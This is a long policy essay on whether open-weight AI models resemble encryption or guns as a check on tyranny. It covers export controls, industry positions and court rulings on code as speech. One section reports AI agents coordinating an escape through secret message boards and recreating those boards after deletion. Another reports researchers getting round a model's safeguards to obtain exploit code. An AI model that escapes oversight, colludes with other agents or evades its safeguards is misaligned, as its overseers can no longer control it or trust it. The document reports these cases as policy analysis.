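Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), remembered Orwell's essay when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a system, and to Stanley it looked like a tank. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, writes that the picture has since become much less clear, and that there are now reasons to hope language models will turn out more like muskets. He does not predict that they will. He names three things to watch:

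- whether training a model remains "big science", like a particle collider or the Manhattan Project, or becomes something many groups can do
- whether people can run the models they want on their own hardware
- whether open models and open research stay healthy

Stanley worries about companies at least as much as governments. If one or a few firms controlled the models everyone used, they could filter what people learn, watch what they ask and shut out anyone they disliked. He adds that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments. He warns that design and law can override a technology's natural tendency. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but a manufacturer can build in a hidden mark that links each copy to the machine that made it.

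Stanley was cautiously hopeful about training. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, but Stanley's *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025) argued that the gains from making models larger had levelled off and that expertise was spreading. He noted that later stages of training were cheaper, though their costs were rising. Frontier models kept improving quickly in 2026, so a plateau is now a poor reason to expect smaller groups to catch up.

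The evidence on local hardware is better. By late 2024 a consumer laptop could run a model as capable as GPT-4, according to Stanley's *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025). One reason is distillation, which makes small models out of large ones. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. TinyBERT, a compressed model, was 7.5 times smaller than the original model and kept more than 96 per cent of its performance.

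Stanley also gives a reason this may not matter much. Anyone can run an email server, but nearly everybody uses Gmail or one of a couple of other large services, because running a server is a nuisance. He still values the option as an "escape valve". Low uptake weakens the comparison with arms more than it weakens the case for private use. Madison's militia needed nearly half a million people to take part, while one journalist with a local model gets the full benefit of keeping her questions private even if nobody else uses one.

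Stanley's *Open vs. Closed* (2025) found that open models had narrowed the gap with the best closed models but not eliminated it. Kimi K3 narrowed it further in July 2026. This supports the comparison with citizens armed with muskets for as long as companies keep publishing such models.

### Guns, lawyers and the balance of power

Dylan Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (2023), published in September on the conservative site American Thinker, applies the gun argument directly to open models in answer to people who compare AI to nuclear weapons. Dean argues that nobody can stop a nuclear missile in flight, so safety depends on keeping such weapons in the hands of a few rational actors who know that they would die too. Guns are different, in Dean's view, because the best answer to a person with a gun is another person with a gun. Dean concludes that it is safest to spread guns widely, because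 the result is tyranny if only the state has them and plunder if only criminals do.

Dean thinks intelligence works the same way. A defendant facing a trained prosecutor is at a disadvantage, so the Constitution guarantees the defendant a lawyer. Likewise, one AI system could offset the advantage that another gives its owner. Dean names Llama 2 and StableLM, two open models of the time, as ways for anyone with enough hardware to "level the playing field, or get close".

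The argument depends on one AI being able to stop another, as an armed bystander might stop a gunman. This is plausible in some cases, such as when a model finds and repairs a security flaw before an attacker's model can use it. It is less plausible when a government uses AI to pick a protester's face out of a crowd, because even an excellent model on the protester's home computer would not stop the camera from recording them.

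Open Source Defense also wants dangerous technology in many hands, and holds that the good uses will counter the bad ones. Its July 2026 essay mainly objects to the influence that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government over their models. The group considers this a greater threat to freedom than any gun control law, and wants the companies to sue. Winning would free the companies from the government, but customers would still be using closed models on the companies' servers. A gun owner in the same position would have to visit the manufacturer every time he wanted to shoot. A reader, rather than the essay, brought up open weights, commenting that the big laboratories' losses and need for physical resources make them easy to pressure, unlike models that run locally.

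Boyle offers even less support, because her argument for a right to technology rests partly on a history in which technology strengthened the American state. Silicon Valley supplied the Pentagon, which bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues for a balance of power without mentioning guns. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, meaning an AI far better at law than any human, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he says a single owner of a superintelligent cybersecurity system could break into almost anything, but universal access would let everybody repair their defences. Zuckerberg concludes that if everyone has superintelligence, people with competing interests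 will check each other, along with businesses and governments.

Dean and Zuckerberg both use the example of a lawyer. A good lawyer protects a defendant because the judge listens to both sides and the police obey the verdict. A tyrant has escaped those limits and could throw away even a flawless petition for a prisoner's release written by a superintelligent lawyer. Equal access to AI may therefore help people defend institutions that still work, for example by challenging an unlawful order while the courts are independent. That is valuable, but Madison expected the militia to win after the government had stopped obeying the law.

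Zuckerberg warns that an imbalance between individuals and the government could lead to a totalitarian state, and he proposes that everyone have a personal AI agent with a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. He also proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with technical staff, so that it can secure important systems before the public gets access. The government would then have the newest models first, as well as more compute. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead in AI "incredibly valuable" in competition between companies and countries, and a government's lead over its own citizens could be valuable for the same reason.

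Open weights are secondary in this plan. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on open models and promises that Meta will release some again soon, but most people would use superintelligence through Meta's own service. A private mode could keep their conversations from the company, but Meta could still close their accounts, either by its own choice or because a government ordered it to.

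## The argument that both comparisons mislead

PGP scrambles messages, so a criminal can use it to hide a plan but still has to carry the plan out. A rifle threatens only people within its range. An AI model that is good at hacking or biology could help its user harm people on the other side of the world, and an agent built on it may do things its user never asked for. Critics therefore think the two comparisons make wide distribution of AI models look safer than it is. Some also think the comparisons make ordinary regulation look like despotism.

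### Wroe on guns and 8.3 billion players

In an August 2026 essay for The Strategist, the site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, institute fellow David Wroe responds to Mark Zuckerberg's claim that a balance of power will keep people safe. The essay, republished by Open Forum, compares this claim to the saying about the good guy with a gun. Wroe grants that the saying makes sense to someone who puts the right to armed self-defence first, but he calls it an ideological principle rather than an evidence-based way to reduce harm. He appeals to gun death statistics but gives no figures.

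This answers the slogan about criminals better than it answers Madison's argument. Wide gun ownership leads to deaths, but those deaths don't show whether armed citizens have ever deterred a government. Someone who believes they have might accept the deaths for the sake of that deterrence.

Wroe's other objection, which does not depend on guns, is that a balance would require the law-abiding majority to cancel out criminals, terrorists and hostile states. During the Cold War, strategists spent careers working out how to keep a nuclear standoff stable with essentially two players. Wroe doubts that anyone can do the same for 8.3 billion people with superintelligent AI. If one person in a million wanted to use it for mass murder, there would be 8,300 such people, and everyone else would have to stop all of them. Wroe also warns that even if a balance is possible, the world might first go through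 a period of "cyber and other security carnage" with permanent effects.

Zuckerberg replies in his essay for Meta that the police and armed forces will have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models. He says those who keep bad actors in check must always have the greater power. That advantage would help against a gang of hackers, but a tyrant commands the police and the army, so it would then be used against the public.

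Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg treats biological threats as a special case, and argues that a strategy with an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable against hacking either. This doesn't quite follow, because a software patch can reach millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Defenders might therefore keep up with attackers in software but not in biology.

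Defenders of open release often say that the alternative is control by a central government and one or two laboratories. Wroe calls this sleight of hand and argues that the real alternative is "responsible, judicious regulation by accountable and elected governments". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on things like accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

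Both comparisons, however, concern governments that are no longer accountable, and later governments inherit the powers that careful ones create, as Zimmermann warned about wiretapping. Elected governments can also use such powers erratically. American restrictions took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, and the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Wroe could answer that this is a reason to write better rules, and that defenders of open weights still have to explain how downloaded models would restrain a government that ignores the law.

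### Anthropic's three measures

In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would be useless, because the likely misusers are not legitimate American businesses. But he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw.

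Amodei asks for three measures instead:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, including by stopping smuggling
- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

The first two mainly address Amodei's greatest fear, which is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He writes that this danger is the same whether or not the state's models are open. The tests would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it shows signs of pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to it, since it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

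Amodei cites biology as an example of a field where attackers may have the advantage. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. He wants tests to determine how real this danger is.

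In his statement, he does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails. The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release, so the same test result might permit a closed release but rule out an open one. Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, points out that Anthropic praised only open models without dangerous capabilities and that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he leaves readers to draw what he considers the obvious conclusion.

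### Masnick's reply

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that Anthropic rejects a ban on open models while asking for a ban on the conditions that make good ones possible. He objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation, which he regards as learning from what one can observe, much like training on published books. He reasons that if tests can detect dangerous capabilities, they will do so however a model acquired them, so the crackdown would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors.

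Masnick accepts that safety testing is important. But he warns that legally required testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, which would leave the public with only a few providers again.

The argument about distillation leaves out Amodei's main reason for opposing it, which is that it helps China's government catch up. But the argument is right that stopping distillation has a real drawback. If distillation helps keep open models close to the frontier, stopping it would widen the gap between the model a citizen can download and the one a powerful state can use.

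Amodei welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing entirely. The exemption would cover a small model that a journalist runs on a laptop, but not a very powerful model trained by a small company, and people who hope to use AI to resist a state need powerful models. Anthropic's conditions are therefore far from a general ban on open weights, but strict tests could come close to banning them for the most capable models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

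Masnick also says that flaws get fixed faster in open software than in secret software, and that Amodei offers little evidence that AI is different. Wroe thinks the comparison with software is wrong, and that releasing a model is more like handing out copies of the best hackers' brains and hoping to give them better intentions. Masnick's evidence is relevant to hacking, where defenders can find a flaw and patch it, but it is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could make a vaccine.

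### Control over the AI systems themselves

Encryption software and rifles have no goals of their own, so both precedents are about how people use a tool. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the columnist Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who has power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Newton's evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated their escape on secret message boards and recreated them after the company deleted them.

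Newton's title comes from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family rules through its near-monopoly on dragons. The peace is brutal, and once two sides have dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war. Newton agrees that concentrated AI power is terrifying, but notes that nobody in the series proposes to make people safe by giving everyone a dragon.

Zuckerberg's answer to loss of control in the Meta essay is more competition. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue their owners' goals, so that the agents check one another as rivals do in an economy. Several frontier laboratories with different values would provide a further check. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to keep its best models to itself, because no other system could then check them.

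This works only if the agents pursue their owners' goals. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions adopt them, alignment must have been solved. But people often trust products with hidden faults, and an agent might behave well on every ordinary task but badly in a rare situation. Agents might also cooperate when their owners expect them to compete, as OpenAI's did. Those agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents with rival owners.

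Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. An AI system that can improve itself might learn to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With a hundredfold gain, a system running on about 1 per cent of the world's compute would match everything else combined. To prevent this imbalance, he proposes that several laboratories reach this stage at around the same time, and that Meta and other large companies build enough compute to devote most of it to people's own goals. Neither remedy relies on individuals running open-weight models at home.

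Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, rejects the whole approach. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he called on governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development and to favour controllable tools. Someone who agrees with him would object to a secret model in a laboratory as much as to a published one.

### Alexander's case for waiting

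Scott Alexander finds the worry about "corporate serfs" persuasive. He writes that there are other ways to stay free in a world with very advanced AI, but that they are fewer and harder. He still doubts that open weights will last, because he expects the public to panic and governments to ban them once criminals do enough damage with them.

He nonetheless advises people who worry about AI not to campaign for a ban now. His reasons are mostly about politics:

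1. Voters and officials dislike paying to prevent a disaster, but they react strongly after one.
2. A warning before the worst harm is likely. Criminals will probably cause billions of dollars in damage before they could bring down the internet, and AI will probably make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.
3. The supporters of open weights are numerous and sure of their cause, so a campaign against them would use up a great deal of goodwill and fail.
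4. Campaigners should save that goodwill for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might come without warning.

Alexander acknowledges a strong objection to the second point. Bioterrorism is rare and AI improves fast, so the short period when AI could make an attack only somewhat worse might pass without anyone attempting one, and the first warning might then be a catastrophe.

He is less worried about open models taking over, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If the closed models are under control, people will have about six months to prepare with their help. A government with access to the best closed models would have the same lead over its citizens.

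If Alexander's forecast is right, open weights are an unreliable safeguard against a future tyrant, because the ban would come during an emergency, when people are most willing to accept new government powers.

### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the open letter had 235 signatories by early August. The original signatories included Microsoft; Nvidia and Dell, whose hardware people need to run a free model; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; and open-model developers such as Mistral.

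OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the most to gain from a crackdown, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to policymakers about Chinese open models shortly before the letter was published, although OpenAI later signed it. Chinese developers can profit from American restrictions too. Zhipu launched its open model GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the ban as proof that customers cannot rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent, The Next Web reported.

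Meta's interests are mixed. Newton observes that Zuckerberg's proposals would help the company by speeding up data centre construction, protecting distillation and loosening limits on training data. Yank-Jacobs adds in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (2026) that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, argue that distributing AI through Meta could give users new abilities while making Meta more powerful. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that paying users would get compute through an auction, where a rich institution can outbid a household. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which gives him a personal connection to the dispute.

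These interests are a reason to check the claims, but some hold up easily. Amodei's point that nobody can withdraw released weights serves Anthropic's interests, but the letter's signatories concede it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work at a Brussels think tank, also concede it in *Beyond the Binary*, which describes open models as a way to broaden access to powerful tools. Amodei also opposes a ban that, by his own account, would protect American AI companies from competition.

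### Points of fact in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much crime a society should accept for the sake of liberty. Much of the rest depends on six factual questions.

1. Can governments stop capable weights from spreading? Bedor expects open AI to arrive whatever policymakers do. Alexander expects a ban after the first serious disaster, and Amodei believes that controls on chips and distillation can limit which models China builds in the first place.
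2. How much did encryption limit surveillance? Zimmermann valued it as a protection for political opponents of autocrats, but states may have found other ways to watch them.
3. Have armed citizens deterred governments, and at what cost? Wroe's gun deaths are evidence only about the cost.
4. Does a citizen or a state gain more from the same model? Gladstein thinks that AI helps dissidents more than it helps tyrants. Amodei fears that it will allow much deeper repression.
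5. Can people rely on a model they hold? Masnick says that users can adjust a Chinese model to deal with Communist Party influence. Newton doubts that even the developers of the most capable agents can reliably constrain them.
6. Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? The letter's signatories say that it does, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The answer may be different for hacking and for biology.

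## Whether governments could stop weights from spreading

PGP went abroad soon after its release in June 1991, yet American companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption overseas until January 2000. The rules stayed in force for years even though anyone who wanted the software could get it, so the ease of copying code cannot fully explain why they ended. Foreign products, commercial demand and lawsuits also created pressure to end the controls, and these pressures do not all apply to weights in the same way.

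### Why the encryption controls ended

Copying made it impossible to keep strong encryption from determined people, and it also made the export rules look arbitrary. The network engineer Philip Karn tested the rules by requesting rulings on a cryptography textbook with complete programs printed in it and on a diskette holding the same programs. In 1994 officials ruled that the book was freely exportable but that the diskette needed a licence as a "defense article", even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the programs in.

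The controls had much more effect on ordinary products. For most of the 1990s, companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used spare time on his institute's computers to break a message that the Netscape web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days. Netscape gave Americans a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break this way, but other companies sold weak versions of their products everywhere to avoid maintaining two. The controls did little to stop an activist who sought out PGP, but they weakened the protection of millions of people who used whatever encryption came with their software.

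Restrictions on exporting American encryption were bad for American business, because foreign customers, such as a German bank, could buy it elsewhere. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong methods.

Congress had already asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the problem. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, recommended that the government promote widespread use of encryption while respecting the legitimate needs of police and intelligence agencies. According to Tech Monitor, the committee warned that strict controls would invite foreign competitors to meet demand that American companies could not. It wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit keys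 easily, and officials to raise that limit as technology improved. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) is a history of the dispute written for the think tank New America. New America's announcement, *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history*, attributes the outcome to policymakers coming to accept that strong encryption was good for the American economy, internet security and civil liberties. On this account the government changed its mind, which does not show that it was physically unable to enforce a rule.

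Lawsuits probably sped up the change. An appeals court panel ruled against the export rules in May 1999, and in September the White House announced that it would relax them. But officials had been loosening the rules in stages since 1996, mostly in response to industry. The government most likely relaxed the controls because copying and foreign products had left them with little benefit, while the harm to American companies kept growing. If controls on weights had more benefit or did less harm, a government might keep them for much longer.

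### How far the same pressures apply to weights

Published weights are about as easy to copy as PGP was, although the files are much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, or about a million floppy disks, whereas PGP fitted on one. That still fits on a consumer hard drive, and a home connection at 100 megabits per second could download it in 31 hours.

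An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous. Even people who want restrictions see the difficulty. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless governments ban the models that fail them, but it acknowledges that many people believe nobody could enforce such a ban on open weights.

Running a large model is harder to hide than copying it. To answer questions at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the 1.4-terabyte version of K3. A government may be able to find that much hardware even if it cannot find the file. Small models would not be exposed in this way, because they run on ordinary laptops.

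Open-weight AI differs from encryption most in its foreign supply. Programmers in 35 countries could write encryption products because the methods were in published papers and the work needed no special equipment. Two countries, by contrast, control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes. Other countries mostly adapt what the leaders publish. The city government of Rio de Janeiro released its own open model in June 2026, but had built it on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Lawfare.

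Buyers whom Washington cuts off can currently turn to China. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July, as Washington considered penalties for Chinese AI companies, Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. If both governments acted, even for separate reasons and without cooperating, they would cut off most of the supply of new frontier weights. Encryption never faced this danger, because no two governments could have stopped people elsewhere from writing encryption software.

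Commercial opposition to restrictions is also weaker than it was in the 1990s, when almost the whole software industry opposed encryption controls. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter had enough influence to make the administration back down, but the leading sellers of closed models compete with open models and could gain from restrictions on them.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

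In June 2026 the United States for the first time applied export controls to AI models rather than to the chips used to train them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, and the company shut both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

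The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also write the demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending an order that had lasted 18 days.

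*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy in Focus, concludes that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, and it would resemble what happened to encryption. But the controls also ended after Anthropic had added safeguards, so the government may have used the controls to get them. The evidence that other models could do the same work comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted. That evidence also covers only one set of flaws, and Anthropic says Mythos is better at hacking than any other model.

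The order does show how completely a government can withdraw a closed model. A single letter cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable, even though the country has working courts and the company objected. This supports the case for private use, since a person who depends on a closed model can lose it overnight. It is not evidence of whether a government could stop a developer from publishing weights.

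The order's legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting someone use a model on a company's server counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Officials might argue that a user can train a copycat model on the answers. But the essay points out that the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. This objection would not protect an open release, because a developer who posts weights for download hands over the model itself.

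### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

The government's next major control targeted hardware. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

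Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between them. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

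The same rule that tightened chip controls in November also formally removed the only export category for AI weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, and King & Spalding noted at the time that it excluded open-weight models. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

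It is too early to know whether the new rule works. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled by early December, so the rule is clearly affecting the market. But SemiAnalysis also estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had already reached China. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and use foreign data centres to run them.

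Policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls on some chips for China, replacing a presumption that the government would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Such frequent changes give foreign laboratories chances to stock up on chips.

Earlier chip controls slowed Chinese developers but did not stop them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the controls limited their computing power, but that DeepSeek still released a competitive open model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Kimi K3 followed in July. British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 recent flaws in a part of the Chrome browser, and it never gained the ability to run its own code. With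 their safeguards switched off, the best closed models did so on about 20. Chip controls may partly explain that gap, but so could better research at the American laboratories.

### Gomes and Khawam on where to apply controls

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, agrees with defenders of open weights that copying is hard to control. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". He argues that controls work reasonably well on equipment that officials can trace but poorly on files. He cites the history by Kehl and colleagues to support his claim that encryption controls failed because code is easy to copy, but this explanation leaves out the commercial pressure.

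Gomes does not conclude that governments should leave open models alone. He wants to move the controls to the chips. Under his plan, new AI chips would contain a sealed security processor, and the first rules would be these:

1. The chips keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved installations, and nobody can make unauthorised copies.
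3. Each chip checks in with a licensing authority at regular intervals, and loses some of its capability if it fails to do so.

Gomes presents this as a way to keep weights widely available and still govern their use, and it might achieve that for most models. But a model that runs only on approved installations is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because a person who downloaded it could not run it without permission. The plan would therefore end open release for the models people would most want for resisting a powerful state.

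He acknowledges that governments could abuse the system to suppress competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. He proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. He also wants public logs, rules that expire unless renewed, and seats for civil society groups on the oversight bodies. If foreign governments held some of the keys, a tyrant acting alone could not switch off citizens' chips. But the tyrant could still send police to take the chips, or block the check-ins so that the chips slow down automatically.

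The plan would take years to have much effect, because existing chips would keep working without the new processor. Smuggling would also continue. Gomes notes that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He holds that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many people depend on and few people control. A government has several places to intervene between the factory and the user:

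1. It can license the sale or rental of chips.
2. It can make developers report large training runs and test the results.
3. It can forbid a developer to publish a model that fails a test.
4. It can order model-sharing sites and cloud companies to remove a published model.
5. It can search private computers for copies.

A government has to control more people at each successive stage. Only a few companies make advanced chips or train frontier models, but millions of people may hold a copy of the weights. The encryption controls applied mostly to the later stages, because writing the software required no rare equipment. Their failure is good evidence that weights would get past controls at the last two stages, but it is little evidence about the first three.

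A tyrant would be freer to act at the last stage than the American government was in the 1990s. The United States never made it a crime to possess encryption software. A government that made it a crime to possess open weights would not have to find every copy, because it could imprison a few people whose laptops held one, and many others would delete theirs. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all. That depends on how much the government is willing to search and punish.

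### What the courts decided about source code

American law might stop the government from intervening when weights are published. In three cases from the encryption era and just after it, courts considered whether the First Amendment protects computer code as speech.

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in his favor. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one.

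The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before speaking. Courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, which the export rules lacked. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds and faced no firm final deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not rule that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the version a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a machine.

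On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein challenged the new rules, and in October 2003 she dismissed the suit because he faced no concrete threat of prosecution.

Accounts of the case differ on who won. Many supporters say it established that code is speech. Patel did hold this in her early rulings, and no higher court reversed them, but the famous appeals opinion has no force as precedent. Other accounts emphasise the dismissal. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, since he could publish his code, but through a change in the regulations.

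Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This opinion still stands. The court also said the government may regulate what code does, and it sent the case back to be decided under the new export rules.

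In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the magazine publisher Eric Corley for posting DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, even in a form that few people can read, but it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or knowingly link to it. The judges held that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it expressed.

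### Whether weights are speech

No appeals court in these cases decided whether trained weights are speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. The courts in the source code cases relied on the fact that people read code to learn what its writer was thinking. Nobody reads weights this way. Training produces them automatically, and even experts can explain only a little of what they do, so they are closer to object code or a machine part than to an essay.

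There are reasonable replies. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine, test and build on them, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his program. *Corley* suggests that code can qualify as speech even when few people understand it. A model is also a tool for producing and receiving text. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, neither of which is speech, because the tax burdened the press. By the same logic, a ban on a model could burden everyone who uses it to write or learn. This last argument is uncertain, because in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

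Whether weights count as speech may matter less than why the government restricts them. Even if they are speech, a court could follow *Corley* and allow a limit on models that help people make biological weapons, provided that the limit did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The First Amendment would give the most protection against a ban meant to suppress ideas, such as a ban on models that criticise the president, which is the kind of ban that people worried about tyranny fear most.

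Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for films in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor must decide quickly, and to refuse a film must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. The court must also rule quickly. A licensing office for weights could work under similar rules. If officials had to prove to a judge that a model was dangerous, it would be harder for them to block models they merely disliked.

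Legal protection is of limited use once a government ignores judges. It can still matter before then, because every model developers publish while the courts are independent leaves copies that a later government would have to track down.

### Printable guns and the right to compute

Both comparisons apply to Defense Distributed, a Texas group that publishes computer files for making guns. In May 2013 it posted plans for a plastic pistol called the Liberator, which anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The State Department ordered it to take the files down under the same kind of export rules that had once covered PGP. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and other sites kept copies online.

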